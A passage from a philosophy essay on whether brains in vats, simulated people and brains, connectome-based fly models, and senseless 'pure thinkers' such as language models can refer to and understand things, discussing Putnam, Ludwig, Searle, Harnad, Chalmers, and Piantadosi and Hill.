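6. So the sentence is not true.

Line 2 is compatible with the vat being among the causes of everything the brain thinks, which it is because it keeps the brain alive. The vat has no special connection to the word "vat", since it contributes just as much to the brain's use of "cloud". But Ludwig (1992) points out in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that if the brains affect one another through the machinery, their word "people" is regularly connected to brains, and their word "world" to the vat. "We are people in the world" might then be their way of correctly saying that they are brains in a vat.

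Putnam argues against sceptics that I am not a lifelong brain in a vat, because I can think about vats and such a brain cannot. Anthony Brueckner objected that I can rely on the claim that I can think about vats only if I already know that I speak English and not the vat brain's language. David Christensen answered that people can know that their own word "vat" refers to vats without knowing which language they speak. The outcome of this dispute affects what we can know about ourselves, but not what a vat brain could understand.

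### What the vat brain's words refer to

The constraint only rules out some referents for the brain's words. Putnam mentions three things that the brain's word "tree" might refer to, and leaves open the possibility that it refers to nothing.

The first candidate is trees "in the image", which Brueckner initially took to mean sense impressions of trees. The brain would then understand how its experience unfolds, such as which impressions follow when it seems to walk round a trunk. But it would struggle to think about a tree in a forest that nobody had visited, because there would be no impression for the thought to be about.

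Alternatively, "tree" might refer to the electrical impulses that cause the brain's tree experiences. The brain would then think about things outside its experience without knowing that they were electrical, much as Oscar in 1750 thought about H2O without knowing its composition. But light strikes my retina whenever I see a tree, and my word "tree" does not refer to events in my retina. If my word refers instead to what usually causes those events, the vat brain's word should likewise refer to what usually causes its impulses.

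What lies behind them is a feature of the computer's program, which is Putnam's third suggestion. Ludwig draws out a surprising consequence. If "tree" refers to whatever regularly causes the brain to think "there's a tree in front of me", then that thing is usually present when the brain has the thought, and the thought is usually true. On this account the brain understands a great deal about its surroundings, which happen to be a computer. It can predict how they will behave and correct itself when it has taken one kind of "tree" for another. (Chalmers later defended a related view, on which virtual objects are real.)

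Whether a brain in a vat can understand anything if its words refer to nothing depends on how words for natural kinds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views. On the first, such a word presupposes that the things we apply it to share some underlying structure. If they don't, sentences containing the word express no thought, although the speaker has the illusion of thinking one. The brain's word "tree" might still meet this requirement, because the program's tree features could share a structure. On the second view, which Putnam held, we could discover that cats are robots, and our word "cat" would have been true of those robots all along. Similarly, "tree" could be true of program features, and the brain would be wrong to believe that trees are plants.

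As Ludwig reads him, Putnam assumes that a lifelong vat brain is conscious and intelligent, and finds it absurd to deny this. His argument therefore supports the weaker externalist thesis, that surroundings help determine which contents a thinker has. It couldn't establish the stronger one in any case, because the vat brain, though cut off from trees, has rich links in both directions with a computer.

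A brain in a vat is still in a poor position. Thomas Nagel objected that if Putnam is right, a sceptic can restate the worry as "perhaps I cannot even think the truth about what I am". Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright argue that this thought needs only very general concepts, such as those of logic, reference and oneself as a thinker. If so, a vat brain could correctly suspect that it was unable to grasp some fact of enormous importance to it, though it could never work out that the fact involved a vat.

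### How much externalism the argument needs

Jesper Kallestrup has pointed out that the vat argument needs only the causal constraint on reference, the claim that a thinker can refer only to things with which it has causal contact. Some internalists accept this constraint while denying that duplicates can differ in content. They can hold that the vat brain and its embodied duplicate both mean by "tree" roughly "whatever kind of thing usually causes experiences like these". This shared content picks out trees for the embodied duplicate and program features for the vat brain, so both satisfy the constraint.

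This internalist can agree that the vat brain's sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is untrue. But some versions of the argument start from the premise that a lifelong vat brain cannot even consider whether it is one. The internalist can reject that premise, because he thinks the brain and its duplicate ask a question with the same narrow content and apply it to different surroundings. Accepting lines 1 to 6 therefore doesn't settle whether the two understand the same thing by "tree".

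### Ludwig's objection

Ludwig accepts that the conclusion would follow from Putnam's theory of reference, but he argues that the chapter fails to establish the theory. In Putnam's examples, people whose minds seem the same from within refer to different things. Someone on the treeless planet could have every image and inner word that I have when I think about trees. Putnam infers that nothing a person can introspect determines what they refer to.

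Suppose that a brain in a vat and I are the same in everything we can introspect, but its word "tree" refers to a program feature. I know what I am thinking by introspection, if I know it at all, and not by checking which things in my surroundings usually cause my words. Since the vat brain and I would introspect exactly the same things, I could not know whether I was thinking about trees or about the program feature. Ludwig regards that as absurd. Putnam could avoid it by giving up the assumption that the two minds are the same from within, but then his examples would no longer show that something beyond what we can introspect determines reference.

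Burge defends externalism against this kind of worry. When I think that I am thinking about water, the second thought takes its content from the first, so I cannot get it wrong, and I don't need to be able to rule out that I am thinking about XYZ. Ludwig considers this a very thin account of what people know about their own minds. Even if Ludwig's objection succeeds, it applies only to the argument of this chapter. He leaves Twin Earth aside and allows that a causal theory of reference could still be true if how a thought seems from within also depends on the thinker's surroundings.

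His second objection is that the vat brain may mean what we mean by "there's a tree" and just be wrong. If I say that the bald man in the corner is a spy when the corner is empty, I am not thinking about any particular man, but my words mean what they would have meant if someone had been there. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because I have met men and corners before, while the brain has never had contact with anything from which it could build up a description of a tree. Putnam can fairly ask what makes its mistaken thought a thought about trees.

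### Last night's envatment

Suppose that surgeons moved a woman's brain into a vat last night without her noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on the usual externalist view her thoughts keep their contents, at least for a while. So when she thinks this morning that she has hands, her thought is still about hands and is false, and if she thinks that she is a brain in a vat, that thought is true.

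A brain that had always been in a vat could match hers exactly at this moment and be receiving the same signals from the same kind of computer. Yet "I am a brain in a vat" would be true when she thought it but not when the other brain did. Since only their pasts differ, Ludwig suggests a natural explanation on Putnam's behalf, which is that the past pattern of causes fixes meaning. My word "desk" means desks rather than diodes because desks have usually caused my thoughts of the form "that's a desk".

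Present contact without past contact has the opposite effect. Suppose surgeons give a lifelong vat brain a body, and it sees an oak for the first time. Externalists say Oscar would be mistaken if he called XYZ "water" on his first day on Twin Earth. If the vat brain's word "tree" has so far referred to program features, the brain makes the same kind of mistake when it calls the oak a tree.

If the past pattern of causes determines content, content can change as that pattern changes. Suppose a word refers to whatever has caused its use for most of someone's life. A woman whose brain was put in a vat at thirty would then start using "tree" to think about features of the program at sixty. No one proposes a rule this crude, and other facts about her matter too. She intends to go on using "tree" as she always has, and some of her memories come from real trees. But each day the program gives her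 new beliefs about particular "trees", and her contact with real trees grows more distant. For a long time there may be no definite answer to whether she is thinking about trees or program features.

She cannot detect the change by introspection. On her first morning in the vat, she is mistaken every time she seems to recognise a tree. Decades later the same judgements are correct, although her powers of recognition and inference have not changed. If getting things right is part of understanding, then, oddly, her understanding has recovered simply because she stayed in the vat. An internalist can reasonably take this as a sign that understanding does not vary with wide content. An externalist can say that she has lost her grasp of one thing while gradually gaining a grasp of another, as might happen to someone who moved abroad and whose words slowly took on the local meanings.

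### Searle's answer

Searle holds that how long a brain has been in a vat makes no difference to what it thinks. Richard Rorty's review of Searle's 1983 book *Intentionality*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Searle's reason. Causes outside us matter to thought only through their effects on the brain, so everything we use to represent the world must be inside the brain. A brain in a vat could therefore have any belief that we have. Searle even says that "each of us is precisely a brain in a vat", with the skull as the vat. On this view, even a brain that has always been in a vat has the same beliefs about trees as its duplicate, though most of the vat brain's beliefs about trees are false.

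Externalists can accept Searle's premise that all outside influences pass through the brain, but this does not show that the brain alone determines what its states are about. Similarly, the sun affects the skin only through the radiation that reaches it, yet an identical burn from a lamp would not be sunburn, because the sun did not cause it.

Searle also argues that causal links cannot supply content. If egg foo yung caused the Chinese symbol for it to appear in his room, he still would not know what the symbol meant. He is objecting to the view that a causal connection is sufficient for understanding, whereas the causal constraint is only that a causal connection is necessary for reference.

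Searle's most interesting move is to include the causal relation in the content. Suppose you are stroking a rabbit and your twin on Twin Earth is stroking another just like it. According to Searle, the content of your visual experience is that a rabbit is there and is causing this very experience. Your twin's experience has content of the same form but concerns a different rabbit, because a different rabbit is causing it. In an interview, Man Without Qualities' *Searle on externalism* (2012), he suggests a similar account of general terms, on which water is any substance that is the same liquid as the cause of this visual experience. He thinks this explains Twin Earth while still letting the mind set the conditions for counting as water.

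When a vat brain seems to see water, a state of the computer is causing the experience. If "same liquid" means only "same kind of thing", the brain's word "water" refers to computer states, and its belief that there is water in front of it is true. This would satisfy the causal constraint, but Searle could not then hold that most of the brain's beliefs are false. If "liquid" really means liquid, the belief is false, as Searle wants, because no liquid is causing the experience in the required way. But then the brain must mean liquid by "liquid" without having had suitable contact with any liquid. The liquid it floats in has no special connection to its use of the word. If Searle explains "liquid" in turn as whatever causes certain experiences, the brain's beliefs are again mostly true.

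To maintain that the vat brain's beliefs are false, he therefore has to reject the causal constraint for at least some basic words and let the brain's own activity determine what they refer to. Putnam would call that magic, whereas Searle regards it as biology, though he admits that he does not know how brains do it. Ludwig thinks causal theories are no less magical, because they do not explain why being caused by a liquid should make a thought be about that liquid.

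## A simulated brain in a simulated world

In Putnam's story, a computer simulates a world for a living brain. Suppose that the computer simulates the brain too. A program tracks every neuron in a woman named Nell, along with the rest of her body, her neighbours, her coat and the rain that falls on it. When the rain soaks through, the program updates the nerves in her skin, then her brain, then the muscles of her mouth, and she tells a neighbour "my coat is wet". She has lived like this since birth, and no signal from outside the computer has ever reached her.

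What is Nell's word "rain" about, and does she understand it? Searle would say that she understands nothing because she is only a program, and that no change in her surroundings could give her understanding. Harnad and Chalmers both give more weight to what a thinker is connected to, but they reach opposite conclusions about Nell.

### Simulations as oracles

Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, describes a challenge from Chris Langton, who helped found the study of artificial life. Langton imagined a program that started from the conditions of the early Earth and evolved simple organisms, then mammals, and eventually Langton and Harnad themselves, having the same conversation they were having in a pub in Flanders. He asked how Harnad could doubt that this virtual life was real. Harnad accepted that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the program, but denied that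 anything in it would be alive.

His reason is that even a perfect description of an object is not the object. An ideal simulation of the solar system would predict the position of every planet far into the future, yet it would contain no planetary mass, motion or gravity. It would contain physical tokens, such as charges in a computer's memory, which the machine rearranges by fixed rules. We can interpret some of these tokens as the position of Mars, and because the program is accurate, that interpretation stays correct. Harnad therefore calls a simulation a symbolic oracle. Like a very long book about the planets, it can be consulted about them but has their properties only under our interpretation.

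Harnad thinks the same is true of minds. Even if a program predicted every letter that a real pen pal would ever write, it would no more be thinking than the virtual solar system is moving. He points out that a simulated universe would not contain quarks, even though we cannot observe quarks. So he sees our inability to observe thinking from outside as no reason to make an exception for it, though people are tempted to.

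Harnad illustrates what the symbols lack with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese could look up entry after entry forever without learning what any of them meant. The symbols need grounding, a connection to the things they are about. Harnad holds that this connection must be causal and must not depend on an outside interpreter.

He therefore proposes a harder version of Turing's test. To pass the Total Turing Test, a robot must converse as well as a person and also discriminate, identify, manipulate and describe the things its words are about. Its words and actions must be consistent, so a robot that talks about cats on mats must be able to find the cat. No program could pass on its own, because the robot needs transducers, devices such as cameras that convert light or other energy into signals.

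Harnad thinks the Chinese Room argument fails against a transducer, such as a camera. If Searle worked only with the camera's output, he would be doing just part of the robot's job, so his failure to see anything would prove nothing about the robot. If he looked at the scene himself, he would see it. Harnad does not require neurons, and he would extend human rights to any machine that passed the test. He cares what a machine is made of mainly because the machine has to be able to sense and move.

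### The virtual robot

The computer scientist David Powers suggested that a simulated robot could take the Total Turing Test in a simulated world. Nell would pass this version easily, since she can tell a wet coat from a dry one, wring out the wet one and describe what she is doing. But Harnad, in *Harnad responds*, dismisses this version as another test of symbols alone. He says that virtual grounding isn't grounding, just as virtual transduction isn't transduction.

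Harnad concedes that a nearly omniscient modeller could use a virtual robot in a virtual world to work out the complete blueprint for a real robot that would pass the test. But he holds that only the real robot would be grounded, and that building it would take more than unplugging the virtual robot from its world and plugging it into ours, just as a virtual planet could not be made real that way. In reply to another critic, Roitblat, he adds that greater precision would not help, because a simulated waterfall is never wet, however closely it approximates a real one.

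The comparison with planets is poor. A virtual planet cannot pull on a real one, but a program that controls a robot can send real motors the same signals it sent to simulated motors. Engineers often train walking robots in simulation and then load the trained controller into a physical machine. Harnad is right that the machine needs real sensors and motors, but the controller may still have had properties of its own before it was connected to them.

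Harnad also says that there must be a real causal connection between symbols and what we can interpret them as being about. We naturally interpret Nell's word "rain" as being about rain, but it has no suitable connection to rain. We could instead interpret it as being about the part of the program that plays the role of rain. Those states of the computer's memory do cause the changes in her skin, brain and speech, and they would do so even if nobody looked at the screen. So Harnad has shown that her word is not about our rain. To show that it is about nothing, he needs the further claim that states of a computer's memory can only be symbols, never the things symbols are about.

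He does seem to hold this, because he says that connections between symbols cannot lead out of the circle of symbols. The dictionary makes that plausible because it contains only words. But most of Nell's program consists of things like rain and coats, which nobody in her world uses as words.

### Virtual rain

*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. The essay mainly concerns brains outside a simulation that receive their inputs from it. Chalmers extends the argument to simulations that contain the brains too, assuming that computation is enough for a mind.

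He starts with our own world, supposing that physicists discover a layer of bits beneath quarks and electrons, changing according to some algorithm. We would still believe that rain exists, but we would conclude that it is ultimately made of bits, just as we once learned that it is made of molecules. He then supposes that beings outside our space and time started the algorithm to simulate a world. That would be surprising, but it would not change our beliefs about the weather. Yet anyone who accepted both suppositions would have accepted that we live in a simulation.

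One could object that some computations underlie real rain while others merely simulate it. Chalmers answers that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could have turned out to underlie it, and that it makes no difference what carries out the computation or why someone built it. He adds that the computation must cause people's experiences in the right way. A simulated storm that nobody is connected to is just a simulation, so in Chalmers's view the simulated people in Hofstadter's dialogue are essential to making their storm real.

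Neo, the hero of The Matrix, lies bald in a tank while he seems to live in a city. Chalmers says Neo is right to think he has hair, because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair. Someone who has always lived in a simulation and thinks "I am in Tucson" is thinking about a virtual place, and may well be there. Nell has always used "rain" for virtual rain, a real process inside the computer, so her word would refer to that process and not to what we call rain. Other words keep their meaning. Chalmers thinks "friend" applies to her friends in the same sense as to ours, provided they have minds.

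Putnam had suggested that a vat brain's words might refer to features of the program because those features cause it to use the words. Chalmers reaches much the same conclusion but rejects this reason, since chemists who spoke of phlogiston had plenty of causal contact with fires and still referred to nothing. He relies instead on what we should say if we discovered that we live in a simulation. This argument is persuasive about us, because we take it for granted that we have thoughts, but less so about Nell, because Harnad doubts that she has any. In her case, the argument depends heavily on the assumption that computation is enough for a mind.

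How much Nell gets right depends on how much the program computes. If it includes coats and puddles but no molecules, she is right that her coat is wet and wrong about chemistry. If it fills in distant places only when someone visits them, she may be wrong about the weather abroad. Chalmers accepts that someone would be wrong about nearly everything outside her if her experiences had no cause and resembled those of an orderly world only by luck. He therefore needs links between a thinker and her surroundings too, though he counts links to a computer.

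Chalmers's book *Reality+* adds an argument about the content of physical theories. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of the book, he repeats its slogan that photons are whatever play the photon role. On this view, physics describes a structure, and a pattern inside a computer can have that structure just as well as anything else.

The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space in experience, and that our spatial judgements cannot be about digital properties. This matters for Nell's coat because wetness involves a liquid spread over a surface, and virtual rain is not spread over anything in the way experience suggests. Chalmers compares space to colour. Apples lack the simple, primitive redness they appear to have, but we still correctly call them red. Likewise, people still have heights even though physicists have shown that space is not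 the fixed container it appears to be.

Christopher Peacocke makes a related point by imagining a world in which sounds affect only other sounds close to them in pitch. Pitch would then limit which sounds can interact, as distance does, without being a dimension of space. Chalmers replies that if pitch had also always caused our experiences of distance in one direction, we would say that a dimension of space had turned out to consist of pitch. He finds the case less clear if pitch plays no part in perception. His defence of virtual space, and so of virtual wetness, is therefore strongest when someone perceives that space.

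### "My coat is wet"

Harnad would say that when Nell says this sentence in the simulation, it means something only to us. We can read the program as containing a woman in a wet coat, but in his view it contains neither. According to Chalmers, if Nell has a mind, the sentence is about her virtual coat and is true.

Now suppose that on Tuesday night engineers copy the part of the program that runs her brain, and on Wednesday they install it in a robot body. They tune the robot's sensors so that a wet sleeve produces the same signals that a virtual wet sleeve did. Someone hands her a coat that has been out in the rain, and she says "my coat is wet".

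If the robot can do everything a person can, it passes the Total Turing Test, and Harnad should accept that Nell's sentence is now about a real coat and is true. The test measures what a robot can do, so it does not matter that she has never touched water before.

Chalmers's view suggests a different verdict. He considers the opposite move, from the ordinary world into a simulation. If someone put him into a simulation yesterday and he now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino, his belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his idea of Las Vegas still refers to the city in the world where he has spent most of his life. Nell has spent most of her life with virtual water, so by the same reasoning her word "wet" still refers to virtual wetness. What she says is therefore false, as when the lifelong vat brain gets a body and calls an oak a tree.

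Harnad thinks meaning depends on what Nell can do with real things now, so on his view the sentence is meaningless to her in the simulation and true in the robot. Chalmers thinks it depends on which things she has dealt with in the past, which makes the sentence true in the simulation and, for a while, false in the robot.

Neither verdict matches her abilities very closely. On Wednesday she hangs the coat up, expects it to drip and chooses a drier one. She can do this because of a program she already had on Tuesday, when she was like the drop of water in the spacecraft cabin. Harnad can say that the sensors and motors are part of what understands, so Tuesday's system and Wednesday's are different systems. But then he has to admit that Tuesday's program was more than a description of a thinker, because it already did everything the robot's controller needed to do.

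On Chalmers's view, Nell says something false but still does everything right, because her mistake is about what kind of stuff is on the coat, and nothing she does with the coat depends on that. If understanding consists in abilities, she understands wet coats on Wednesday morning. If it also requires her words to be true of them, she may not understand them until the reference of her words shifts, which could take years.

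### Agent, body and world

Harnad treats everything in a simulation as a matter of interpretation. Kanai and Ma think this conflates several relations. One system simulates another when an observer can read its states as standing for the other's, as meteorologists do with a climate model. It implements a computation if it meets roughly the conditions Chalmers set. It realizes the computation if the states involved are also the system's own distinctions rather than groupings an observer has chosen. It duplicates the other system only if it has the same physical makeup as well.

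Neither a film of a brain nor a file listing its connections realizes anything the brain does. Simulating a brain depends on an observer, but realizing its organization does not, so Nell's program could do both.

Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organization, then anything that realizes the organization of a conscious brain is also conscious. They do not claim that ordinary computers can realize this organization, and they leave open which level of detail in it matters.

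Kanai and Ma do discuss how much of the world a simulation must include. Some theorists believe that consciousness depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. Kanai and Ma reply that, if so, the simulation must reproduce the organization of agent, body and world together, with a counterpart, which can be virtual, for every part that matters. A simulated brain without a body might therefore lack the consciousness that Nell, who has a body, a coat and weather, would have.

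Their distinction between simulating and realizing also applies to content. It supports the claim that virtual rain really causes Nell to say "rain", whatever anyone takes the program to represent. Their result about consciousness is harder to extend to content, because Twin Earth suggests that a brain's organization does not determine what its words refer to. Including the surroundings does not solve this, because Earth, Twin Earth and Nell's world could all share the organization that links people to lakes, pumps and wet coats, and "water" would still refer to something different in each.

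The shared organization might preserve the fact that the word refers to something. Suppose a word has content whenever something in the speaker's surroundings regularly prompts its use and the speaker can act successfully on the information it carries. Nell's world has that pattern, so her words have content. On this assumption, a complete enough simulation of her surroundings is enough for Nell to understand something, but what she understands still depends on what those surroundings are made of. Harnad would reject the assumption because he thinks words must be connected to something other than more symbols.

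### Simulated flies

Nobody has built anything like Nell. As of late 2026, the most advanced simulations of a whole brain in a body are of fruit flies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also mentions work on worms and virtual zebrafish. The fly models start from a connectome, a wiring diagram that lists which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Researchers reconstruct it from electron-microscope images of an animal's nervous system.

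Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model, shown by the company in March, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. When the virtual fly's legs or mouthparts touch virtual food, the program activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The fly walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. But only a handful of neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal acts, and they say the fly's vision has little effect on its behaviour.

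*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons that covers the nerve cord as well as the brain of one adult female. The researchers did not train the network, and they kept the settings of an earlier brain model. They tested it without a body on 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know, and seven met criteria written down in advance. For example, sugar neurons activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter neurons suppressed it.

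Fixed rules in the body turn odours and approaching objects into sensory neuron firing, and turn leg neuron firing into steps. The simulated fly reached an average of 30.25 of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 5.8. They also disconnected the fly's senses and replayed the intact fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position. In this replay, it found 2% of the sources in an arena, compared with 94% when the network could respond to what it encountered. Success depended on continuing contact with the virtual odour, not only on the right sequence of movements.

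The network does not know where the food is, though it appears to. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's two sides and turned the body. The network supplied one number, the valence, which determined whether and how strongly the fly turned towards the odour or away from it. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the setup and confirmed that the fly's success depends heavily on the rule. His intact fly found 22.8 of the 32 sources with the rule on, but only 1.9 with it off, no better than a random walk. When he fixed the valence at +1, flies with intact, shuffled and damaged networks all did about equally well. So even if the network's states are about virtual odours, this experiment gives no reason to think that any of them represent where an odour is.

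Muñoz Arias also ran two complete connectomes, one from a female with 155,858 neurons and one from a male with 166,700. Sugar made the mouthparts extend in every run, and a reflex that resists a push on a leg persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. Neither network could produce six-legged walking or stable flight without an engineered controller. A trained interface can hide such gaps. Minnick and colleagues cite a case in which a worm's connectome controlled a fly body that walked like a fly, because the decoder had been trained to imitate flies. According to The Transmitter, Brunton similarly warns that this kind of training can reproduce fly behaviour very well even when the model is not biologically realistic, and Brunton's team built a model to illustrate the problem.

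Harnad's description fits these simulations fairly well, since their makers use them as oracles to predict what living flies will do and then check the predictions against the animals. The network responds to virtual odours through a few rules that people wrote, in a world that contains little besides odours, walls and approaching objects. So even if the virtual odours are real, as Chalmers could say, there is little for a simulated fly to be right about.

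### What a scan carries over

The fly models differ from Nell because each began as a living animal that had smelled and tasted real things. A model made this way might inherit some of the animal's past contact with the world.

Suppose Nell's program is a brain scan of a real woman who often got caught in the rain. Chalmers distinguishes someone who has recently entered a simulation, and whose thoughts still get their content from the old world, from someone who recently came into existence with a full set of memories but no such past for them to be about. The scanned Nell resembles both, because she is new but real puddles helped cause her memories of puddles, through the woman's brain and the scanner.

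The scanned Nell's words can get their reference from the woman's past even if she is not the woman and that past is not hers. The man in the marketplace refers to Feynman through other speakers, and the scan likewise passes on the woman's words, along with her intention to keep using them as before. So on an externalist view, the scanned Nell's first "my coat is wet" is about real wetness and is false, like the thoughts of the woman whose brain surgeons put into a vat last night. After enough years of virtual rain, "wet" may come to refer to virtual wetness, and the same sentence could then be true.

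Even a Nell whom programmers wrote from scratch has some link to our rain, since they modelled her weather on it and her neighbours speak a language that came from ours. But this link is weaker, because the whole community has always used "rain" for what falls in their simulated world, and no one there intends to keep to the programmers' usage.

None of this would satisfy Harnad as long as either Nell stays inside the computer. The woman's past contact with the world could explain why we interpret the program's symbols as we do, but it would not enable the program to deal with real rain.

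Existing fly scans preserve much less than the imagined scan of a woman. A living fly learns to avoid an odour when certain synapses weaken. A connectome records how many synapses there are but not how strong each one is, and Minnick and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength. Their model therefore probably lacks most of what the fly had learned about particular odours in her lifetime. It does keep the wiring that leads from sugar neurons to the mouthparts, but the fly owed that wiring largely to her ancestors' encounters with sugar.

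The model can also acquire a history of its own. Minnick and colleagues let the synapses weaken while the simulated fly foraged and received a punishment signal, and afterwards none of 20 flies reached the odour they had previously approached. Punishment without the odour had the same effect, so the flies were not yet learning about the odour. The network's smell circuits were active even when no odour was present. After the researchers turned down one class of synapses, those circuits became much quieter without the odour, and only flies that had experienced the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour. If that aversion is about anything, it is about a virtual odour, because the model has never encountered any other kind.

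## A thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. It could not sense even virtual rain like Nell's or virtual odours like those of the simulated flies. If such a being could understand something, then understanding does not always depend on perceiving a world.

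### Whether pure thinkers are possible

The idea goes back at least to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but isn't using them. Chalmers knows of no human who is one, and suspects that someone born without working senses, including bodily ones, would never learn to think. So he asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs that starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

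Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, one without senses, is conceivable, and that what seems conceivable is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. Some concepts, such as red, plausibly consist partly of sensory representations, and some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, plausibly depend on the thinker's environment. But to rule out pure thinkers, these claims would have to hold for all concepts and all thoughts. Chalmers finds these stronger claims much less plausible, and he adds that even if every human concept had a sensory basis, an AI system's concepts might not.

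Thinking could also have a hidden nature that requires senses, much as water turned out to be H2O. The imagined system would then only be "schminking", which resembles thinking. Chalmers doubts that our concept of thinking works this way, and says schminking would be about as good as thinking anyway.

Chalmers is right about Putnam's and Burge's arguments, but he does not answer Davidson's separate argument that thought requires another creature and a shared world. Someone who agrees with Searle will also say that we have only imagined a machine deriving formulas and assumed that it thinks. Chalmers admits that his case is far from conclusive, and it mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who think a mind needs senses.

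### What a pure thinker could think about

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have the concepts of logic as well as arithmetic, and the concepts of itself, thinking, causes, laws and truth. It could judge that it thinks and therefore exists. It could wonder about the world beyond it, for example whether another thinker exists or what causes its thoughts. It could even entertain a detailed scientific hypothesis, if the hypothesis described only lawful relations among unnamed quantities. If it could introspect, it might find patterns in its thinking and build a small empirical science to explain them.

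A thinker without senses would lack a full grasp of redness, pain and loudness, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think "that one" about an object in front of it. Chalmers doubts that it could think about water or Barack Obama in the ordinary way, since this seems to require a connection to them, though it might form a description that happened to fit. Space is a harder case because the thinker could master geometry as a mathematical theory, but Chalmers is inclined to think that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it.

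He calls such beings largely structuralist thinkers because, except when thinking about minds, they could think about the world only in terms of how its parts are related. A pure thinker could therefore never think what Nell thinks about her coat, though it could think that some unknown thing stands in some unknown relation to another.

### Lacking senses and lacking contact

A system without senses can still have causal contact with the world, and externalism concerns only that contact. Chalmers counts a system as sensing if it has inputs from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representations. A system can have some of these without the others. For example, a mind whose experiences of trees arose by chance would have sensory experience but no contact with trees. A system that receives only text has contact with the world, whether or not we call reading a sense.

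Chalmers explores the second possibility with a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. When someone tells it that Obama comes from Hawaii, it can start to think about Obama, because a chain of uses connects the name to the man. If two physically identical thinker/talkers were on Earth and Twin Earth, their word "water" would refer to H2O and XYZ respectively. A thinker/talker would still only partly grasp "red", like a colour-blind person who uses the word knowledgeably.

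Removing the text might not remove all contact with the world. If engineers built a pure thinker with the word "water" already in its program, it would have an indirect link to water through them, like the link that a Nell written from scratch has to our rain. To isolate a pure thinker completely, we would have to suppose that it came into existence by chance, as Putnam supposed of his vat. It would still need a power supply, but the power supply would have no special link to any of its concepts, just as the vat has none to the brain's words.

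### Meaning as conceptual role

If a concept in an isolated mind doesn't get its content from anything outside, the content may come from the mind's other concepts. On conceptual-role accounts, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, especially the inferences it takes part in. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate this with the physical law that force equals mass times acceleration. The equation does not quite define any of its three terms, and most people can say little about what forces or masses ultimately are, but people who use the equation are clearly thinking something.

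Their other main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make from pheromones. Nobody learned the word by encountering all these things. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters so that the letters get delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

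They apply this account to language models. A model that represents stamps as going on letters so that someone will deliver them has acquired part of the concept's role. The text it learned from carries information about such roles because people with those concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. They argue that we must examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what the model means, and that its training data alone is not enough.

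The stamp example shows that a list of past stamps does not determine the concept. It doesn't show that relations among concepts could determine it on their own, because we explain "stamp" in terms of letters and payment, which people have seen and handled. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim this either. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not others. If it matters for "water", then a system needs some link to water to have the whole concept.

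Conceptual-role theories differ in how much they count as part of the role. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes three versions that the philosopher Robert Brandom distinguishes. His own, strong inferentialism, counts inferences, the situations in which people apply a concept, and what they do as a result, so it includes something like Putnam's language entry and exit rules. Brandom calls the version that counts just inferences between thoughts hyper-inferentialism. It is the only version a pure thinker could satisfy, because a pure thinker has no entry or exit rules. Internal duplicates would share the inferential part of the role, which makes it a candidate for narrow content.

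### One pattern, many subject matters

The standard difficulty for such a view is that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject. In the slides for his address, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), Chalmers imagines a system that learns about the New York subway from questions and answers, including the answer that City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street. Suppose a pure thinker has a theory about four things, a, b, c and d, which says that a relation R holds only from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. At least two readings make the theory true.

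| In the theory | As a subway line | As a list of presidents |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8th Street | Bill Clinton |
| b | Prince Street | George W. Bush |
| c | Canal Street | Barack Obama |
| d | City Hall | Donald Trump |
| R | is followed by the stop | is followed by the president |

The thinker can correctly infer that d is three steps from a, but nothing in the inference makes it about stations rather than presidents. The thinker could add more relations, such as which stations connect to other lines, until the presidents no longer fitted, because a richer theory fits fewer familiar subjects.

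But adding relations does not help if any relation may count as R. We can number four pebbles and let S hold from the first to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth, and in no other case. The pebbles then fit the theory too. In general, we can pair the members of any two collections of the same size and stipulate that S holds between two things in one collection exactly when R holds between their partners in the other. The British mathematician Max Newman used this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that, on Russell's view, we could discover by observation only how many things there are.

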